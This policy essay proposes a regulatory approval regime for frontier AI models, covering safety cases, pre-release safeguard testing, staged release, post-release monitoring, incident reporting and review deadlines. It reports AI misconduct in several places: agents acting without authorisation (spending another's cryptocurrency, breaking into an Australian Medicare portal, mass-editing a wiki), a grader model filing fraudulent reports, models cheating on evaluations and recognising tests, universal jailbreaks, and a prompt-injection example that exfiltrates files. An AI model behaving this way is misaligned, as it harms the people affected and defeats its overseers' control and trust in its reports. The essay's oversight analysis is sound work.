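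The best compromise is probably to treat the specific requirements as a minimum and add one general requirement, that the safety case as a whole holds up, which reviewers can test however they like. The regulator also needs a way to deal with surprises, as the FAA does with its special conditions. For example, if checkpoints show that a model will be able to browse the internet by itself, the regulator might require it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. Some abilities may only show up in the finished model, so the regulator should be able to add a requirement even then, but only with written reasons and only for something the checkpoints hadn't revealed.

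This planning need not delay the release much. The developer can submit results as each one is ready, and the regulator can publish standard ways of meeting common requirements, as the FAA does.

### Fixing the version that reviewers test

Developers often change their models and safeguards, so reviewers need to know exactly what they are testing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists an October update for both models and an addendum for Luna dated 29 October.

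Two versions of a model with the same name can differ a lot. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Before testing starts, Model A's developer should give the regulator a complete record of what it plans to release. The record should cover the weights, the product's built-in instructions, the monitoring software and its settings, the tools the model can use, and the limits on each user. If reviewers find a flaw and the developer repairs it, the reviewers should repeat the attack that worked and a sample of the others, since a repair can create a new flaw.

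As the one exception, a developer that discovers a serious weakness in its safeguards should be able to tighten them at once and tell the regulator afterwards. It should still have to ask the regulator before loosening them.

### What government testers have found

Governments already test some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. The main testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Under earlier names, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and shared their findings with the company before the model was released, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

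The tests in the table come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for nearly any forbidden request.

| Model | Testers and subject | What they found | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August 2025 | UK AISI: safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks | OpenAI repaired the product and improved its monitoring |
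| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI: product security | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI: hacking ability | The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts | No reported change |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | UK AISI: hacking ability and safeguards | The model completed the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts; testers found a universal jailbreak | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final version |

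These tests found problems, and OpenAI fixed many of them. The 2025 work on biological misuse went particularly well. It lasted more than three months, with meetings about once a week, and each time UK AISI broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again. According to VentureBeat, 16 other outside researchers, all with relevant doctorates, submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds.

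Testers need to attack the whole product, as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows. ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and log in to websites for its user. CAISI's team had early access to it and later attacked the released version. The team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and the team wouldn't have found it by questioning the model alone.

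The GPT-5.5 test is the best argument for giving a regulator a binding decision on release. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had some evidence that the safeguards worked, because the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate outside campaigns. But a regulator could have asked for a working copy and waited a few more days.

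None of these accounts mentions government testers delaying or stopping a release. The clearest recent delay was a company's own decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough.

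UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) described three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks including the report, tests with some manual work take another one to two weeks, and full expert testing takes several weeks. Doing all three could easily take more than a month. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the June executive order asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. That is enough time for the automated and partly manual tests, but tight for full expert testing.

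The American programme is growing but hard to judge from outside. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI will also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them.

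Voluntary access can also end suddenly. According to Politico's sources, cited by Kelly, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share their new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British regulator that could keep a model off the British market wouldn't have had to depend on the goodwill of the companies or the US government.

In the same 2024 paper, UK AISI said the science was not mature enough for outside tests to certify a model as safe. This gives regulators good reason to treat test results as evidence for a safety case, and not to base the release decision on a score alone.

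### How many attacks a safeguard test needs

Suppose reviewers make 1,000 independent attempts to get Model A's public version to help with a serious cyberattack, and all of them fail. This result offers limited reassurance because the developer expects about 200,000 similar attempts each month after release (all the Model A figures here are invented).

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To get a 95% upper bound, reviewers look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

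(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%.

At that rate, 200,000 attempts would produce about 600 successes a month. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test is too small to show it. A version that allowed 200 successes a month would still pass the test 37% of the time.

| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Possible successes a month |
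|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 6 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

Reviewers need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 474,000 in total, with no further successes. If the developer fixes the vulnerability instead, the count should restart from zero because the earlier attempts tested different safeguards.

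One person making 300,000 attempts at ten minutes each would need about 28 working years, so software has to make most of them. This is feasible, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attempts are independent. Automated attacks are often rewordings of a few ideas. If the 300,000 attempts consist of 300 methods with 1,000 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a method succeed or fail together, reviewers have tested only 300 methods. They can claim only that fewer than about 1% of such methods work.

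The calculation also assumes that testers notice every success, that their attacks resemble real ones, and that the success rate stays the same. Real attackers reuse and share whatever works. Once one of them has a universal jailbreak like the one for GPT-5.5, the success rate for everyone who copies it could jump from almost zero to almost 100%. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026 UK AISI published a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

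Some differences between testing and real use make a developer's safeguards look weaker in tests than they are. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI's testers. By the end of the tests, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed an ordinary attacker and eventually banned the account.

Reviewers should also measure how much expert work it takes to find a jailbreak. Model A's 20 outside hackers work for four weeks, about 3,200 hours in total, and find none. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of about one jailbreak per 1,070 hours. That's far better than six hours, but 500 equally skilled people who each spent ten hours a week on it could still find up to about five jailbreaks a week. Most hobbyists are much less skilled, so the real figure should be lower.

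I would not, however, expect any test of affordable size to rule jailbreaks out, 

so the certification basis should require both kinds of test and also a plan for closing a jailbreak quickly once somebody finds one.

### Why a good result can mislead

Testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 67% of the time with one attempt and about 90% with five, according to OpenAI, though with wide margins of error. In the simulated network attacks, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit. Their scores are therefore minimum estimates, and an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better.

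The regulator should ask for a curve showing how the score rises with effort, as OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6. If the curve is still rising at the end, reviewers should extend the test or assume a higher score.

Some tests can overstate a model's abilities. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get a high score without having the skill being tested, so reviewers need to read the records of each run.

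A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found clear signs that GPT-5.5 recognised an alignment test in 22% of samples, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These figures count only samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being tested. In another test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score badly on purpose. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but it showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of those samples, so it might not be as honest if it thought the situation was real.

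Models can also behave worse when they take a situation to be a test. The Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had explained away evidence that they were not in a simulation.

More realistic tests help predict how often a model will fail after release. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last reply, so the test uses messages from real users. It used this method to estimate that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The errors were larger for rarer failures, and the failures that matter most for approval are very rare.

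*Certified Safe* says testers should draw out a model's abilities using the methods people will have in the planned setting, along with the best current software for getting more out of a model. Better software may appear a month after release, and the developer may connect the model to new tools. Reviewers can leave some margin by testing the model with more tools than it will have at launch. The approval should then exclude any tool they haven't tested.

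### Approving models or particular uses

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, brought together experts on the FDA and on AI and concluded that FDA-style approval fits particular uses of AI better than general models. For example, to assess a system that helps nurses calculate drug doses, a regulator could collect 5,000 real cases, compare the system's answers with those of pharmacists, and count the dangerous errors. It could also check whether the system is useful, which AI Now thinks regulators neglect. For a general model, somebody would have to identify all the possible harms in advance, and AI Now suspects this may be impossible. It suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system, and requiring developers at least to document their general models.

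*Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model and deliberately leaves out the applications that other companies build on it. To deal with unknown harms, it proposes approving a model only for a stated setting and looking for missing dangers through threat models, commissioned studies and public comment. Public comment exposed several loopholes in America's 2022 export controls on chips. These measures only partly solve the problem, because people can use a public chatbot for almost anything.

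Requiring approval only for particular uses of a model would miss the worst misuse, which won't come from a product that anyone submits for approval. Criminals who want to lock a hospital's records, for example, will use the general model directly. A weakness in that model also carries over into every product built on it, and the makers of those products usually can't repair it. AI Now calls approval before sale potentially the most powerful point at which to regulate, because that is when companies have the most reason to comply. If only particular uses needed approval, a developer could publish a model's weights without reaching that point.

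AI Now is right about most ordinary harms, such as wrong doses or biased hiring, which medical and employment regulators can judge much better than an AI regulator could. Approval of the general model should cover a short list of catastrophic dangers, and the regulator shouldn't present it as a guarantee that the model is suitable for any particular use.

### Choosing the form of release

A regulator that isn't ready to approve a full release often has better options than refusing.

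| Form of release | Safeguards that remain | What the regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release through the developer's own service | All of them | Order the developer to restrict the model or switch it off |
| Staged release to a growing share of users | All of them, with fewer people exposed to a failure | Hold back the next stage |
| Release to vetted users | Identity checks and logs, often with fewer refusals | Remove a user or end the programme |
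| Release of the weights | Only what training has built into the model | Nothing about the copies people have already downloaded |

*Full release* lets the most people benefit, but strict safeguards also get in the way of honest users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI admits that this causes friction. It lets users retry blocked requests with a less capable model, which seems a sensible compromise.

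*Staged release* limits the damage from a mistake in the tests. If Model A starts with 1% of its expected traffic, it will face about 2,000 attacks a month. At the 0.3% bound from the first test, up to six of those would succeed, compared with up to 600 at full traffic. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6, continuing to test its safeguards during a preview period. The developer should have to show good results before each expansion, because a timetable alone would let it expand after a bad month. Even good results may overstate the model's safety, since clever attackers might save their best methods until everyone has access.

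*Release to vetted users* suits a model whose most dangerous skills are also useful for defence. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to only about 50 companies at first, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI offers its riskier cyber abilities to defenders whose identity it has checked. This lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before criminals have a comparable model. Deciding who qualifies is difficult. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the June executive order has no public criteria for its trusted partners. An approval should state the criteria, because otherwise the developer's biggest customers may get access first.

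*Release of the weights* lets researchers study the model and small companies run it cheaply and privately. But nobody can recall the weights, and anyone who has them can switch off the monitoring and train the model to stop refusing requests. Removing dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, but UK AISI found in October 2026 that for open-weight protein models this protection didn't necessarily survive further training. Reviewers should therefore train the model further themselves and judge it on what it can do afterwards. The regulator should refuse to allow the release of Model A's weights, because the model's safety case depends on keeping its hacking ability away from criminals.

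Developers will object that a similar open model will soon be available. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. CAISI put one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier across a broader set of tests. If an equally capable open model is already out, refusing to let Model A's developer publish its weights does little to protect anyone. If none is, the refusal may delay public access to that capability by only about half a year, which is still valuable if the vetted defenders use the time to repair the software that Model A can break into.

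## Watching the released model and reopening the decision

Reviewers test one version of a model with a fixed set of tools for a few weeks. After release, millions of people use it in ways no tester tried, the developer keeps changing it, and attackers share methods that work against it. A regulator that decides only once will therefore soon be relying on outdated evidence.

### What only use reveals

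Some failures are too rare to show up in tests. If Model A does something seriously harmful once in 5 million sessions (all figures for Model A are invented), reviewers will probably never see it, but 40 million public sessions will produce about eight cases.

Other failures depend on how people use the model. OpenAI built one model to work on its own for very long periods. It first gave access to a limited group inside the company and monitored their use. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This resembled a small-scale cycle of approval, monitoring and reapproval, except that OpenAI made every decision itself.

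Release also exposes the model to users and tools that were not part of the review. For example, a shop might connect Model A to its payment system, and a fraudster might then find that a carefully worded complaint gets a refund every time.

Users don't notice every failure either, so a regulator that waited for complaints would miss some. OpenAI uses AI models to search for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These are roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models, and some of the violations appeared to be ones that users couldn't notice.

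### Duties after approval

*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator issue two documents with each approval. The deployment card would state where and how the developer may offer the model, and the instructions for continued safety would state what the developer must keep doing afterwards.

The most important of these duties is monitoring, because the others depend on somebody noticing a problem. For agents, software can check each action and stop a session that looks wrong. OpenAI offers this to companies that build on its models, but its *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the software can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The regulator should therefore require a measured detection rate, as in Model A's monthly test with hidden attacks. Monitoring also means that software, and sometimes staff, will read private conversations. The approval should limit who can read them and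 how long the developer keeps them, but the developer needs some records to investigate an incident.

Incident reports should come in stages because early accounts are often incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies added to their first accounts of the 2026 incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

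The code also states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. The principle will be easier to maintain if the regulator punishes late reports much more severely than prompt ones.

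A periodic review catches gradual changes that never cause a reportable incident. For example, Model A's developer could repeat the main tests every six months, using the best attack methods and software then available, and compare the results with the approved safety case.

Outside researchers need assurance that the developer won't close their accounts for finding flaws, and legal protection if they test in good faith. They also need the developer to answer their questions. For example, if a researcher finds an unknown AI agent posting on a website, the developer should have to say within a few days whether the agent is one of its own.

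### Which changes need a new review

Developers change their models so often that a regulator can't review every update. Under the European Commission's code, developers run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, user access or what the model can do with its tools. But an approval system needs a rule that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

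A workable rule is for the developer to ask, before each change, whether the change could make any claim in the safety case false. If it plausibly could, the developer runs a set of quick tests agreed with the regulator. If every result stays within the approved range, the developer can make the change and notify the regulator the same day. If a result falls outside the range, or no test covers the claim in doubt, the change is material and has to wait for a new review.

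| Change to Model A | The developer can go ahead | The developer has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| More training | An update improves its French, and the quick tests stay in range | Its hacking score rises above the approved range |
| New tool | A calculator | A tool that sends emails without asking the user |
| Removed safeguard | A new filter replaces an old one and stops just as many hidden attacks | The developer switches off a filter because it annoys honest users |
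| Wider group of users | Ten more security firms pass the same checks | The public gets the version meant for security firms |

Further training is the easiest of these to underestimate. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that training a model further on harmless data could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so even the French update needs the quick tests.

Tools can be dangerous in combination. If Model A can read web pages and send emails, an attacker can hide an instruction in a page and have the model email out a user's private files. The developer should test a new tool together with all the existing ones.

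A safeguard can also weaken gradually. Suppose Model A's monitoring stops 92% of hidden attacks, and each of ten updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point. Each drop looks unimportant, but together they lower the rate to 87%, below the 90% that the developer promised. The quick tests should compare each update with the version that reviewers tested, rather than with the previous one.

Giving more people access to the model can add risk even if the new users are just like the old ones, because twice as many users will make about twice as many attacks. If the safety case assumed 200,000 attacks a month, the developer should have to go back to the regulator before expanding access to a level at which it expects 400,000.

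To save time, the regulator can approve some changes in advance. The FDA already does this for makers of AI-based medical devices, who submit a plan that describes the changes and how they will test them. Model A's developer could get advance permission for monthly updates within set limits.

### How incident disclosure worked in 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models acting in ways nobody had authorised. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four most recently published cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent somebody else's money to complete a task.

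The cases Forlini describes arose during training and testing, so they are weak evidence of how often released models misbehave. They are much better evidence of how quickly a leading developer notices and discloses misbehaviour.

Disclosure was voluntary, and OpenAI didn't disclose everything it knew. From mid-May its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had known about the agents' edits for weeks when outside researchers published the story in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". But a regulator needs to count similar cases, because they show whether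 a problem is getting worse. Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers soon found signs of the agents on several more websites.

Later that month OpenAI set itself deadlines. It would publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those that involve other organisations, would take longer (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The deadlines are a real improvement, but they allow the longest delay where somebody outside the company may need to act.

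The Australian Medicare breach is the best-documented example of such a delay. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

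| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have heard | 92 |

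OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The result could have been much worse, because the weakness stayed open for 12 weeks without the portal's owner knowing.

Existing rules would have prevented only part of the delay. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it sent the email. California allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York's law will allow 72 hours. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk,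 so this breach probably wouldn't have counted.

All these deadlines start when the developer finds out, and up to 54 of the 83 days had passed by then. A company that rarely looks at its records can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened. The law needs a separate deadline for detection. It could require developers to check all records of agents with internet access within, say, 48 hours, and the regulator could test compliance by planting incidents.

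The Australian government also lost time because OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. A regulator should run a reporting line staffed day and night and pass each warning directly to the affected organisation.

### Counting Model A's incidents

One condition of Model A's approval is that the model causes at most one serious incident per 10 million sessions. After 40 million sessions, four incidents would be tolerable. The regulator has to decide how many more than four it can attribute to chance.

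If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. For a model exactly at the limit, the chance of *k* incidents is

e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ *k*!

Adding up the probabilities for ten or more incidents gives 0.8%, so a count of ten is strong evidence that the model is over the limit. The table also shows how often a worse model would reach that count.

| Incidents in 40 million sessions | Chance if the true rate is at the limit | At twice the limit | At three times the limit |
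|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 69% | 95% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% | 28% | 76% |

The regulator should investigate every serious incident, because if it did nothing until the tenth, it would usually miss a model with twice the permitted rate. After the seventh incident, it should have outside reviewers look for a common cause and repeat the relevant safeguard tests. After the tenth, it should treat the condition as breached. The developer would then have to switch off the functions involved until it had found the cause and shown that the repair works.

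The regulator shouldn't wait for a count of incidents if a single one is bad enough. One case in which Model A helped somebody make a dangerous virus would disprove a claim in the safety case.

Even if the regulator counts only four incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per 10 million sessions, more than double the limit. If the regulator repeats the check for every 40 million sessions, a model exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of reaching ten incidents in at least one of 12 checks. This is a good reason to respond to a count of ten with restrictions and an investigation, and to fine the developer only if the investigation finds a fault.

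The incidents also may not be independent. If eight of the ten happened in the week after somebody posted a jailbreak online, the developer has one urgent problem to fix, and the average rate is nearly irrelevant.

Developers can lower the rate of serious incidents per session without making the model safer. If Model A's developer adds a free homework helper that doubles the number of sessions but causes no serious incidents, the rate halves. The condition should count only sessions in which the dangerous functions are available, and should define in advance what a session and a serious incident are.

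Under-reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose the true rate is three times the limit, so the regulator should expect 12 incidents. If the developer finds and reports them all, the chance that the count reaches ten is 76%. If it finds and reports half, the chance falls to 8%. If it finds and reports a third, the expected count is four and the chance of reaching ten is 0.8%, the same as for a model at the limit with perfect reporting.

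Reporting could easily be that poor. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that typically about 94% went unreported. If Model A's incidents went unreported at the same rate, four reports would mean about 67 incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public accounts, so it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or never caught. Automated monitoring can fail too. According to Forlini, one of the models that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found on 6 October.

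The regulator can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing the developer's list with outside reports. Suppose the developer's monitoring finds six incidents, and users and researchers report four, two of which the developer also found. Monitoring found half of the outsiders' cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases, and the true total is about 12. Only eight are known, so a simple count would have missed the breach. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, and it will be too low if both groups mostly notice the same obvious incidents.

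Planted incidents measure more directly what share of incidents a developer reports. If it reports only half of the planted ones, a model at the limit should produce about two reports, and seven would be very unlikely, so the threshold for a breach should fall from ten to seven. Without this correction, a developer that looks harder for incidents would be more likely to lose its approval than one that ignores them.

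### How often approved drugs and aircraft need action

Drug regulators have long experience of discovering problems after approval. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later had a serious safety action. The actions were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval.

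Doctors can use most of these drugs safely once they know about the problem, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. But it suggests that an AI regulator should expect to revise many approvals even if its reviews are good. Four years would be far too slow for AI, because most models would have left the market by then. An AI regulator could act faster because developers can record every session, while drug companies depend largely on doctors to report problems. The 2026 cases show that these records help only if somebody looks at them.

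Promised follow-up studies have a worse record. Woloshin and colleagues (2017) checked 614 studies that drug companies had agreed, or been ordered, to do in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, the companies had completed just over half of the studies and hadn't started one in five. An AI regulator should narrow a model's approval automatically if a study is late, rather than rely on reminders. For example, the approval could exclude the group of users that the study was meant to cover.

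Aviation regulators can act much faster. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. It let them fly again only after inspections, under a procedure it approved on 24 January. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The approved design was sound, but Boeing hadn't built that aircraft to match it. An AI regulator faces the same problem if a developer runs a model that differs slightly from the one reviewers tested.

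The FAA had acted much more slowly after the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. While Boeing worked on the software, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on new instructions to pilots, a weak response to an unrepaired fault. It grounded the fleet in March 2019, three days after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

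### From tighter conditions to withdrawal

The regulator should choose the mildest step that makes the safety case true again. If eight of Model A's ten incidents happened while the model was browsing the web by itself, switching off browsing may be enough. If the cause is a group of criminals with hundreds of accounts, the developer could tighten its identity checks and lower the limits on each account.

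When the cause is less clear, the regulator can stop the developer from adding users, restrict the model to vetted customers, or require the developer to go back to an earlier approved version. Suspension fits cases where nobody knows the cause and the next incident could be catastrophic. Withdrawal ends the approval permanently and makes sense if the developer can't repair the model or hid incidents.

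Companies already have similar steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists xAI's, which include limiting functions to trusted users, revoking accounts, shutting systems down temporarily and notifying the authorities. Under xAI's framework, though, the benefits of a release can outweigh the risks that a test finds, so a bad result may not lead to any of these steps. A regulator should decide in advance which finding triggers each step. It should let officials do more than that, but require them to publish their reasons if they do less.

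After a suspension, the developer should restore the model in stages, beginning with a small share of its former traffic. The developer would have to explain the cause, show that the original attack no longer works, and let reviewers try variations on it.

*Customers who depend on the model* make it harder for a regulator to take strong action. Suppose 300 hospitals use Model A to sort urgent messages from patients. If the regulator switches it off on a Friday night, some patients may wait dangerously long for a reply. Officials may therefore hesitate even when leaving the model on poses a greater risk to everyone else. Users have objected to losing a model even when much less was at stake. When OpenAI removed its older GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days.

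The best solution is to prepare in advance. The developer should keep an earlier approved model ready, and large customers should practise switching to it at least once a year. Switching won't help if the earlier model has the same weakness, so hospitals also need a way to manage without any model. The regulator could let named essential users keep using Model A for a few more weeks under close monitoring, provided their use isn't the source of the danger.

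*Copies held elsewhere*, by cloud companies and large customers, may keep running after the developer has obeyed the order. The developer should keep a register of every copy and have contracts that require each host to shut down on request. It could also build the hosted copies so that they stop working unless they receive a new digital key every day. A determined host might get round this, and a copy in another country may be beyond the regulator's reach, so an approval should limit where copies can be sent.

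Openly released weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall them. The regulator can order public websites to remove the weights and forbid companies from selling services based on them, but this makes the model less convenient to use mostly for people who obey the law. The regulator can also warn the likely targets of an attack.

If Model A's weights were released, nobody could check whether the model stayed within its incident limit, because the developer couldn't see or count the sessions. A regulator that approves open weights is therefore unlikely to learn how often the model causes harm, and should ask for evidence that would still be convincing if attackers had several years to work on the model with better tools than anyone has today.

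## Deadlines, staff and protection against misuse of the power

A developer with a finished model and expensive chips needs to know when the regulator will decide. The law therefore has to set a deadline for each review and specify what happens if the regulator misses it.

### When the deadline passes

Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA acted. Thalidomide nearly reached American pharmacies this way. The company that wanted to sell it applied in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. *Certified Safe* credits the 1962 amendments with extending the deadline to 180 days. The amendments also required the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold, so a drug now stays off the market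 if the agency is late.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule closer to the 1938 one. Its blueprint for a federal law would eventually require the government's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. If the centre ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when the centre is most overloaded.

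Suppose a regulator with real approval power used the same default, received 60 applications a year and had enough staff to review 45. Fifteen applications a year would succeed without a finished review, probably including the most difficult ones, because those take longest. A developer could also improve its chances by applying in a busy month or by sending 10,000 pages of test records in the last week.

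| If the regulator is late | Who gains from delay | Where the rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| The application succeeds | The developer | Small changes that the developer can easily reverse |
| The application fails | Officials who would rather not decide | Applications that the developer has stopped answering questions about |
| The regulator gets a short extension | Nobody much, if it can happen only once | New training runs and releases |
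| The regulator's order lapses | The developer | Emergency suspensions of a model already approved |

Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems right for the main decisions. For the release of Model A, the regulator might have 60 days and one extension of 30. To use the extension, it would have to publish which test was unfinished and refund part of the developer's fee. After that, the head of the agency would have a week to decide based on the available evidence. If the regulator caused a gap in the evidence, it should at least consider a small staged release. A developer that still had no answer could ask a court to order a decision but could not release the model in the meantime.

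The review period should pause while the developer owes the reviewers something, such as a working copy of the model. Otherwise the developer could use up the period by stalling. Officials could also stall, so the law should make them list everything they need in the first ten days and justify any later request in writing.

Even a sensible deadline can make decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Some of those drugs may have been harder cases, but the finding is still a good reason to make the extension easy to use once.

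### How many people the regulator needs

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each produces four major models a year and each model needs three decisions, the regulator has 60 decisions to make. If six reviewers spend four weeks on each one, the work comes to

60 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 person-weeks.

At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 33 full-time reviewers.

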